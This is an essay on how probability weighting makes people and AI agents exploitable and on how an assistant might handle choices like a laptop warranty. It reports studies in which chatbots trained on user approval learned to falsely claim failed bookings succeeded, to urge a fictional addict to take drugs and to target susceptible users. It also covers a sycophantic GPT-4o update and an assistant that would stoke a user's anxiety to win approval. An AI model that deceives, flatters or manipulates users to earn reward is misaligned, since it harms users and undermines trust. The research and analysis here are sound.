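Most people do stop gambling, and clear money pumps are hard to find. In the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, the questioner had looked for months without finding a convincing case. The closest example in the replies was an acquaintance who repeatedly bought a games console, realised he could not pay his rent, and sold it at a loss. Other participants suggested that people refuse offers that look like a trick, change their behaviour after they have lost money, or run out of money. One pointed to penny auctions, which charge a fee for every bid and whose customers seem to gradually learn and leave. These anecdotes describe limits on exploitation that the formulas leave out.

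The discussion also returned to what a gambler wants. Some participants argued that she pays for excitement, as a cinema-goer pays for a film, and so loses nothing she values. Others replied that this does not describe gamblers who want to quit and can't.

Competition between sellers also limits exploitation. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) models an economy in which consumers may have unusual preferences and any beliefs about their own future behaviour. It shows that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, although a monopolist could have exploited the same consumers. If one dealer earns $100 by leading a customer around a cycle of trades, another can offer her the same trades for less, until no profit is left. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that when trading is costly, such losses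 are plausible only if people mispredict their own later behaviour, as the naive chooser in the common-ratio money pump does.

This protection has two gaps. First, the theorem rules out only sure losses, and somebody who buys a ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 might win. Competition should still push the price of that ticket towards $10, but sellers can also compete by offering longer odds and larger prizes, which she values more. Second, the theorem applies in equilibrium, but Azevedo and Gottlieb show that the standard competitive model has no equilibrium if firms can offer prospect-theory consumers any gamble. The two results do not contradict each other because they concern different models: Laibson and Yariv assume preferences that are separable over time.

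Restricting the seller's offers can help too. Liu, Miller and Psomas consider a seller with several items and four restricted ways of using chance. In three of them, the seller can earn at least a fixed fraction of what offers tailored to the buyer's exact weighting curve would earn. It does this by selling either each item at its own fixed price or all of them together at one fixed price, whichever brings in more. Knowing how the buyer distorts probabilities can therefore raise the seller's revenue by at most a fixed factor in these cases.

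Hinnosaar is more pessimistic. Even a seller who may not use random draws or charge losing bidders can make unbounded profits, because the other bids already make the outcome uncertain. Liu, Miller and Psomas assume that each dollar counts the same, while Hinnosaar's result requires that additional losses eventually count for almost nothing. Tversky and Kahneman's value function meets this requirement, although the effect of additional losses shrinks slowly.

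### How training could find such offers

If training rewards a system for evaluators' approval, it also rewards the system for offering whatever they overvalue. The system can therefore learn to make offers like these without knowing about prospect theory or aiming to harm anyone.

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant spend an average of $10 compensating each dissatisfied customer. The assistant can give $10 in cash or any ticket from the table. Customers rate the offer when they receive it. If their ratings follow the median parameters, they will rate a 1% chance of $1,000 above the cash, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 million above that. Each round of training makes the highest-rated offers more frequent, so the assistant moves towards the longest odds available. If it gives the million-dollar ticket to 1,000 customers, there is a 99% chance that none of them receives anything.

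The same process applies to unlikely losses. With the median parameters for losses, a person would pay about $26 to remove a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the average loss is $10. An assistant that earns approval for its advice would therefore learn to recommend overpriced insurance or expensive precautions against unlikely accidents.

Better predictions of the evaluator's choices would make exploitation worse if the system were rewarded for being chosen. A prospect-theory learner with an accurate estimate of her weighting curve can predict which tickets she will overpay for, whereas a less accurate model would find them only by trial and error.

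Probability weighting affects a rating only if the evaluator gives it before the outcome is known. If the customers rated their tickets after the draw, almost all of them would be rating a losing ticket, and training would move away from the long odds. Ratings given after the outcome have a different weakness when the labels are only good or bad. A delivery route with a 1% chance of a collision would get about 99 good labels for every bad one, and the bad label would not record how much worse a collision is than a short delay.

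### What experiments with user feedback have found

In the best-known experiment on exploitation learned from feedback, which involved no gambles, Williams, Carroll and colleagues used KTO to train chatbots on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The chatbots learned to tell users what pleased them. One assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and a therapy chatbot encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take drugs. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and target those users while behaving acceptably with the rest. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

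This is direct evidence that a model trained on approval can learn to find individual users' weaknesses without anyone intending it to. The users were language models instructed by the experimenters, so the experiment does not show how many real people would be susceptible.

A milder form of the problem appeared with real users in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update also included other changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

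In 2026, Waldner and colleagues addressed risk more directly by simulating simple two-player games between reward-maximising AI agents and simulated humans who follow prospect theory. One aim was to find out whether human biases give the AI agents a systematic advantage. The simulated humans differ from the AI agents in their reference point, loss aversion and probability weighting all at once, so if the AI agents had an advantage, we could not tell which of these differences caused it. Waldner and colleagues present the work as an early framework for analysis, not a prediction of human behaviour.

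None of these studies isolates probability weighting. Flattery and false reports of success also work on people who weight probabilities correctly, because they change people's beliefs or feelings. A suitable experiment would offer human evaluators lottery tickets with the same average payout but different odds of winning, train a system on their ratings, and check whether its choices shift towards long odds. To separate the effect of weighting from that of the value function, the experimenters would first need to measure each evaluator's utilities, for instance with the trade-off method.

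### Systems that copy human weighting

The second kind of exploitation involves a system that acts for the evaluator. Suppose a shopping agent has learned from her choices to pay $15.50 for a 1% chance of $1,000. She might buy a few such tickets a year before losing interest, but the agent could buy 1,000 in a day. That would cost $15,500 and return $10,000 on average, and she would have about a 95% chance of losing money overall. In practice, her boredom, her suspicion of strangers and her habit of checking her bank balance protect her, but a model fitted to single choices copies her probability weighting without these safeguards.

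It is unclear whether language models learn human probability weighting from their training text and feedback. *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (2025) tested models with questions adapted from economic questionnaires and found that prospect theory did not reliably describe their choices, especially when words such as "maybe" replaced numerical probabilities.

The blog post *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (Velez, 2026) compares a language model with two agents trained by reinforcement learning. All three cross a grid beside a cliff, while a random wind sometimes pushes them towards the edge. Paths further from the edge are safer but longer. One trained agent maximises its average reward, and the other maximises the value that cumulative prospect theory assigns to its total reward.

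In the first of three versions, each step deducts one point, a fall deducts 30, and the wind blows 10% of the time. The reward-maximising agent took the middle path most often, in 57% of runs. The prospect-theory agent took the safest path in 58% of runs without loss aversion, and in 79% with a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25. The language model fell between these two, taking the safest path 70% of the time.

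That similarity is weak evidence of human-like weighting. A language model that considered a fall worse than 30 points would also stay away from the edge, as would one that could not work out the odds and played safe. The figures for the prospect-theory agent are also hard to interpret. If its reference point was zero, every outcome in this version was a loss, so raising the loss aversion coefficient multiplied the value of every path by the same number and could not change which path was best. The increase from 58% to 79% would then have to come from the training process, for example because larger numbers outweighed the bonus the agent received for varying its actions.

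The theory's predictions also depended on settings that Velez chose. In the third version, Velez set the reference point near the best result the risky path could give, so the safe path counted as a loss. The prospect-theory agent then took the risky path in 28% of runs, while the reward-maximising agent never did. Velez concludes that cumulative prospect theory may not be the best tool for matching AI decisions to human ones.

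The common-ratio questions would be a better test of a language model, because no utility function can explain a reversal between them. But the original questions and people's usual answers appear in many textbooks, so a model might reproduce the human pattern from memory. The experimenter would need to use new amounts and probabilities, and to check whether the model behaves the same way when it takes actions as when it answers a questionnaire.

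### Whether capable systems would stop being exploitable

One might expect the problem to disappear as AI systems improve. According to a well-known argument, a series of trades can lead an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility to a guaranteed loss. Developers will try hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent system will not let others exploit it in this way, so advanced AI will obey the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.

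Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that this reasoning fails at two points. The first is the claim that every violation leads to a sure loss, since nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. Someone who will accept no risk of a particular outcome violates continuity, and she will pay a penny to remove that risk however small it is. She gets something for her penny, so the trade is not a sure loss, though it may look foolish. This gap does not protect a system with human probability weights, because such a system violates the independence axiom, and Bales accepts that there is a money pump for independence.

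Bales doubts that pressure to be competent would remove every exploitable weakness. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Such a weakness does harm only if somebody knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it. That person could often achieve the same thing in other ways, such as using false information or better knowledge of the market, which work just as well on an expected-utility maximiser.

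Obeying the axioms also has drawbacks. Training a system to obey them takes effort that could have made it better at something else, such as financial reasoning. If a system describes the world in enough detail, maximising expected utility exactly requires more computation than any system could perform. And an AI system that helps to train its successor may have reason not to make the successor's preferences more consistent than its own. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might then use resources to get something that the original system considers worse.

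Bales concludes that advanced AI will probably be pushed part of the way towards maximising expected utility, particularly in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. He supports this claim about tendencies with analogies and an informal weighing of advantages and disadvantages, but does not estimate how strong the push would be.

A system that copies human probability weighting is easier to exploit than Bales's general argument suggests. An adversary usually has to discover what a system's unusual preferences are, but the approximate shape of human probability weighting has been in textbooks for decades. An adversary with a copy of the system could also test offers on it until one worked. Bales similarly mentions that access to an AI system's source code could make some forms of exploitation more likely.

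Whether training pressure makes an agent more or less exploitable also depends on how developers measure competence. If they score a shopping agent by how much money its owner has at the end of the year, overpaying for long shots will lower the score, and training will tend to remove the habit. If they score it by how often its choices match the owner's, for example with an action-regret score based on her own distorted valuations, overpaying raises the score, and further training makes the agent easier to exploit.

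## What an aligned system should do with choices that can be exploited

Suppose an AI assistant is ordering a laptop for a woman, and the shop offers a $30 warranty. The laptop has a 2% chance of needing an $800 repair, which the warranty would cover, so the warranty is worth $16 on average. The assistant has learned from her past choices that she would buy it. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses gives a 2% chance a weight of 0.062. To her, the risk is therefore as bad as a sure loss of about $50 if she values losses in proportion to their size, or about $34 with their median value function. Either way, $30 seems a good price to her, and the shop keeps $14 of it on average.

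An assistant cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether her weighting is a mistake or reflects something she cares about. If it is a mistake, buying the warranty wastes her money; otherwise, declining it leaves her with a risk she would rather have paid to remove.

She might also have an ordinary reason to buy. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, expected utility theory recommends the warranty as long as she has less than about $1,040, because an $800 bill would take most of her wealth. From here on, we assume she has enough savings that expected utility theory recommends declining.

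### Whether people regard such choices as mistakes

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people to judge their own choices. They count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and seeing the conflict. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They decided whether to adopt each of six axioms as a rule that would choose for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. Anyone who did not adopt a rule made those choices herself.
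2. They chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to provoke violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

Their pay could depend on any of these decisions. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each axiom. Only about 10% adopted the control rules, which reversed the axioms, so participants were not simply accepting whatever the experimenters offered. But adopting an axiom did not help people follow it. Participants violated the axioms they had adopted 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the axioms they had not adopted.

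The table shows how participants dealt with the conflicts. In the few remaining cases, they changed both the rule and the choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms together | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence | 24% | 28% | 38% |
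| Stochastic dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The overall figures suggest that people often see their violations as mistakes. The support is weaker for independence, the axiom that probability weighting violates. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 34% of conflicts, but they also changed them to fit reversed independence in 24%, although Nielsen and Rehbeck had deliberately made that rule unappealing. Some of the changes to fit independence may therefore reflect a general willingness to follow rules. The comparison is rough because only 29 conflicts involved the reversed rule.

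Leaving a conflict alone also doesn't show that someone stands by her choice. Participants left about half of their violations of stochastic dominance in place, though hardly anyone would defend picking the worse lottery. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people may find it harder to see why their choices break a rule about mixtures of lotteries, and that some participants had grown tired of revising.

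In an online follow-up on the independence axiom, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to satisfy the axiom. That fits poorly with the idea that people revise because they have thought harder, though Nielsen and Rehbeck call the analysis only suggestive. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) also points out that both main ways of running such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching", so people may revise partly because of what they were taught.

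### The same pattern without risk

One task in Oprea's experiment with boxes of money removed the risk by paying each lottery's average for certain. Nobody has a good reason to value a certain $2.50 at $5, so any distortion in that task is an error.

The pattern usually attributed to probability weighting was 97% as strong in the riskless task as with lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Across participants, the sizes of these distortions in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern for lotteries but not for riskless payments, which is what we would expect of everyone if it came purely from attitudes to risk. Oprea concludes that the distortions are largely mistakes, and that judgements about people's welfare should not accommodate them.

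Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attribute the similarity between the tasks to a confusing design. In their reanalysis, the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. Those participants also violated stochastic dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the distortion disappears among the other 25% only in the median, and that these participants' average valuations of riskless payments still follow the pattern.

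Both sides can be right about the numbers, because most of the careful participants may have valued the riskless payments correctly while a minority made large errors in the direction that prospect theory predicts. The blog Data Colada adds that Oprea's paper does not explain how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory. Oprea replied that he had not rejected prospect theory. He said that it has always been a description of behaviour, and that his evidence concerns what it describes.

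An assistant could give its own user a version of this test. It could ask her to imagine 100 envelopes, two containing an $800 bill each and the rest empty, and ask how much she would give to avoid having to pay the average of all 100. The average is $16. If she would give $30, she has misjudged an amount, and the assistant can tell her so. If she would give only $16 but still wants the $30 warranty, she is paying the other $14 for relief from the risk itself.

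### A reasonable concern with the worst case

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that paying for such relief can be rational. In a passage from her 2013 book, quoted in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), she describes people who agree on how good and how likely each outcome is but differ in how they pursue what they value. One would rather guarantee herself something moderately good, while another would rather keep open the possibility of something very good. Neither has miscalculated, and Buchak sees no reason why both must judge a gamble by its average.

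For a gamble with two outcomes, her theory gives the value

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to the chance of escaping the worse outcome. With utility equal to money, going without the warranty is then worth

−800 + 0.98² × 800 ≈ −32

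She would pay up to $32 for the warranty, although she knows the odds and has done the arithmetic correctly. The formula is a form of rank-dependent utility, but Buchak offers it as a standard for rational choice, not as a description of how people choose. The formula violates independence, so Buchak's defence of it needs an answer to Gustafsson's money pumps. One possible answer is the dilemma Thoma puts to the critics.

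Buchak's argument covers only part of what people do. With the median parameters, the woman who buys the warranty would also pay up to $18 for a 2% chance of winning $800, which is worth $16 on average. Somebody with r(p) = p² would pay at most 32 cents for that ticket. Her theory allows other shapes of r, but concern with the worst case justifies only the warranty. A person who buys both needs another reason for the ticket, such as enjoying the suspense.

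### Correcting the distortion

In 2001, the economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed interpreting people's choices with prospect theory and then acting on expected utility. Analysts who advise on medical and other decisions often measure utility by asking either what sure amount would be as good as a gamble, or what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as a sure amount. Under expected utility, the two questions should give the same utilities, but they give systematically different ones. In the economists' experiment, correcting the answers for probability weighting and loss aversion removed the discrepancy.

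An assistant that follows this proposal declines the warranty. Across 50 such offers, it saves the woman $700 on average, and no seller can profit from her weighting. It still respects her view of how bad an $800 bill is, and replaces only the weight she gives the 2% chance. If Oprea is right that the weights come mostly from error, she would want a competent helper to do this.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that distorts them. They see no psychological evidence for such an inner agent. Even someone who reasoned perfectly might choose differently when the same options were presented differently, because good reasoning alone does not determine what she wants. The number the assistant gets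 after the correction may therefore not correspond to any preference of hers.

The correction also depends on which parts of her behaviour the assistant treats as distortion. If it removes the weights but keeps the median value function, she should pay at most $9 for the warranty. If it also removes the value function's curvature, the limit is $16. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide what counts as her utility.

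### Acting on the user's own attitude to risk

In an OpenAI-funded report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who secretly makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the client ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a means of having money, but if she cares about not having her savings put at risk, the adviser still harmed her.

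On the second view, the assistant should buy the warranty, and declining it would leave her worse off even if the laptop never breaks. Clatterbuck and colleagues find this deference most plausible for an assistant that represents someone, for instance by writing her emails and arranging her meetings. Other people treat its decisions as hers, and she may not recognise herself in decisions much bolder or more cautious than her own.

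For systems that people use as tools, they suggest instead that the developer offer a few fixed levels of caution and publish how each has performed, as investment firms do. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A shopping assistant could offer a "cautious" setting that buys cover priced at up to twice its average value, which allows the $30 warranty, and a "neutral" setting that never pays more than the average value.

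To copy her attitude, the assistant first has to measure it. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting a model to hypothetical choices between lotteries, because the results change with the stakes, the probabilities and how the question is asked. They think it is more reliable to ask people how willing they are to take risks in general. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the answers to that question gave a fairly good estimate of people's overall readiness to take risks. But the answer is coarse, so an assistant that knows only that the woman is "fairly cautious" cannot tell whether $30 is too much to pay for $16 of cover.

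A person may also have more than one attitude to risk that an adviser could copy. Someone who avoids every risky investment can end up with too little to retire on, which may be what she fears most. An adviser who defers to her must choose whether to follow her caution about individual investments or her fear of running short in retirement.

Buchak has argued that an assistant that does not know the user's attitude to risk at all should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This is an attractive default for a surgeon or a pilot, but a shopping assistant that followed it would buy the warranty for every unknown customer, and shops would soon learn to rely on that. Even if the assistant has measured the user's attitude well, deferring to it gives sellers a reliable buyer for anything she overvalues.

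### Refusing only what nobody would want

A developer can limit that damage by having the assistant follow her attitude except where it leads to a dominated combination or a money pump. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a broader version, deference with guardrails, which also rules out unreasonable attitudes. A self-driving car, for example, should not copy an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit.

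The warranty example illustrates the narrower rule. Suppose the shop also sells the same cover in four parts, each for a different fault with a 0.5% chance of occurring. Under the median parameters, she would pay up to $12 for one part when she judges it by itself. If the shop charges $11 for each part, an assistant that copies her separate choices will spend $44 on cover that it could have bought for $30. She would rather keep the $14 difference, whatever her attitude to risk.

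By following the rule, the assistant will catch this if it checks the whole basket before paying, and it doesn't have to judge whether her weighting is a mistake. Her own judgement also supports the rule, since Rabin and Weizsäcker found that most people reject dominated combinations when they see them side by side.

However, a rule that blocks only sure losses stops very little exploitation, because most exploitation does not involve a sure loss. It allows the $30 warranty, which leaves the buyer $770 better off if the laptop breaks, and it allows overpriced lottery tickets. A seller who knows the rule can keep nearly all of the profit by leaving the buyer a small chance of coming out ahead.

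Checking for sure losses can also be difficult. With 20 open yes-or-no decisions, the assistant has more than a million combinations to compare. To stop a money pump, it must also decide which trade to refuse, and it cannot work that out from her separate choices.

### Asking in more than one way

The assistant could also let her decide after seeing the choice from several sides. In online discussions, alignment researchers have suggested that a system should make only those changes that everyone affected both understands and endorses. They had groups of people in mind, but the same test can apply to one person whose judgement changes with the description. The assistant might tell her the following:

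- For $30, she can remove a 2% chance of an $800 bill.
- Of every 100 people who buy the warranty, about 98 get nothing back.
- Fifty warranties like this one would cost $1,500 and save $800 in repairs on average.

With the median parameters, she accepts a single warranty but rejects the fifty when she judges them together. Going without all fifty is as bad to her as a sure loss of about $780, far less than the $1,500 they would cost. She then has to decide which judgement to act on. She may say that she hadn't thought about how the fees add up, or that she knows they do and likes not having to worry.

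This gives the assistant information that no set of choices contains, and the assistant does not have to assume that she has a hidden consistent preference. Even Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their corrections only when the analyst cannot discuss the biases with the person.

But she may not reach a settled view. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 47% of their conflicts with the independence axiom unresolved, after an explanation and with money at stake. The assistant still has to buy or decline, so it needs one of the other policies as a default. Questions also take her time, and few people would want to read three descriptions to save an average of $14. It would make more sense to ask her once about all small warranties, and again only when much more is at stake.

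The proposal works less well when a decision affects many people. Almost every action has side effects on someone, and a system that waited until everyone understood and agreed would rarely act.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against trying to match her preferences, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change and conflict across contexts. If she wants one warranty but not fifty, there may be no single preference for the assistant to match. They propose that a general assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and that a narrower system should meet standards suited to its task. The people a system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards.

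Human professions already work partly this way. As Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, bar associations set rules for how lawyers must treat their clients, and a doctor does not have to order every test a very anxious patient would like. A financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but the adviser does not have to help.

A standard for shopping assistants might require them to state what a warranty is worth on average, to accept no commission from the shop, and to buy insurance only against losses that would cause hardship, unless the user asks for more. The assistant would then decline the $30 warranty, tell her so, and buy it if she objected. It could do this without measuring a weighting curve. The ban on commissions would also protect her from a conflict of interest that does not appear in any of the formulas.

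But the standard has to specify how cautious the assistant should be, and that is the original disagreement. "Insure only against losses that would cause hardship" is close to the advice of expected utility theory, while "follow the client's instructions" amounts to deference. Negotiation could settle on either, and the shops that sell warranties would want to take part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their paper covers many topics briefly to set out a research agenda, so it can reasonably leave such details open. But their proposal still leaves the disagreement for the negotiators to resolve.

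### Training evaluators to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues change the evaluators instead of the learner, to try to obtain judgements that fit the learner's assumptions. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training described at the start.) Horter and colleagues' method, by contrast, down-weights biased-looking judgements after people have made them.

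Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A learner can assume that people prefer the path that collects more points, or that they prefer the path that departs less from the best possible play. The researchers call the second assumption the regret model. The two assumptions can predict different preferences, because the vehicle can pick up coins while driving away from its destination.

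Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other:

- **Showing the numbers.** They displayed each path's points or its regret to 39 and 43 participants, and compared them with 42 who saw neither. Both groups moved significantly towards the model in question. Real developers could not do this, because it requires knowing the true reward function.
- **Teaching the model.** Groups of ten learned to calculate points or regret, and their answers then fitted the model much better. When participants moved on to a different game, the training in points carried over but the training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired them.
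- **Changing the question.** Groups of nine saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" in place of "Which path do you prefer?" The shifts were small, and only the first was statistically significant.

The learned reward functions usually improved too. But the learner did worse with participants trained in points than with untrained ones, and in a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one model moved answers significantly towards another. The experiments were small, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not study risk attitudes, though they think their methods might extend to risk attitudes.

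If they do, a developer could teach evaluators to multiply the cost of a repair by its probability before judging a warranty. The woman would then buy the warranty at any price below $16 and refuse it at any price above that. A learner that assumes expected utility would correctly infer that an $800 repair is as bad to her as losing $800. The developer would no longer need to estimate a weighting curve, which was hard to separate from her values.

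The same training would remove any considered caution from her answers. If she holds Buchak's view and would gladly pay $32, the learner will wrongly infer from her trained answers that she does not mind the risk, and it will fit those answers so well that the error will not show. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments cannot show whether training leaves people's values unchanged, because the experimenters told participants how many points everything was worth, and the participants' own values were not involved.

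### Where the policies agree and part

With the median parameters, a warranty that costs less than $9 is a good buy by every calculation above, and one that costs more than $34 is a bad buy by all of them. The policies part over prices in between. They also treat the two offers in the example differently:

| Policy | The $30 warranty | The same cover in four parts for $44 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the distortion | Declines | Declines |
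| Act on her attitude | Buys | Buys, if it judges each part separately |
| Act on her attitude, but refuse sure losses | Buys | Declines, and buys the $30 version |
| Ask in several framings | Depends on her answer | Declines, once she sees the total |
| Follow the norms of a role | Depends on the norm | Declines |
| Train evaluators to use averages | Declines | Declines |

Whether declining the warranty is paternalistic depends on how the assistant does it. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an account on which paternalism means interfering with a person's autonomy, without her consent, because one believes it will benefit her. If she chose a "neutral" setting and can reverse the assistant's decisions, the assistant is following her instructions when it declines. If it corrects her choices without telling her, or hides the offer because it expects her to accept, it is paternalistic even though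 it saves her money. A professional norm that she cannot waive is also paternalistic, as are guardrails that go beyond preventing sure losses and forbid any attitude the developer finds excessive.

Deference can lead the assistant to manipulate her if training rewards it for purchases that she approves of, even though deference looks like the policy least likely to do so. The assistant could earn more approval by describing broken laptops vividly, which would make her more anxious and more glad to have the warranty. It would then be acting on an attitude to risk that it had changed. The chatbots trained on simulated users' approval showed that this can happen without any intention to deceive.

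Asking her in several framings is open to the same abuse. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, describing the same chances in two stages reversed the majority choice, so whoever picks the descriptions has some control over her answer. A system that earns reward when she agrees will learn which description to show last. The developer can reduce this risk by fixing the descriptions in advance and making sure neither the assistant's reward nor the company's income depends on what she decides.

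Training evaluators carries a subtler risk because it can shape their preferences before anyone records them. If a developer teaches people to judge by averages and then reports that they prefer average-maximising systems, that result largely reflects the training. Developers would preserve some evidence of what evaluators think if they explained the purpose of the training and let evaluators mark judgements where they disagree with the rule.

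The case for following her attitude is also strongest when she alone bears the risk, as she does with the laptop. A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian injures someone who never answered the learner's questions. An owner who underweights that danger is not entitled to have the robot copy her, however carefully she has thought about it. If she overweights it, the extra caution takes more of her time but protects other people, so there is less reason to correct it than to decline the warranty.
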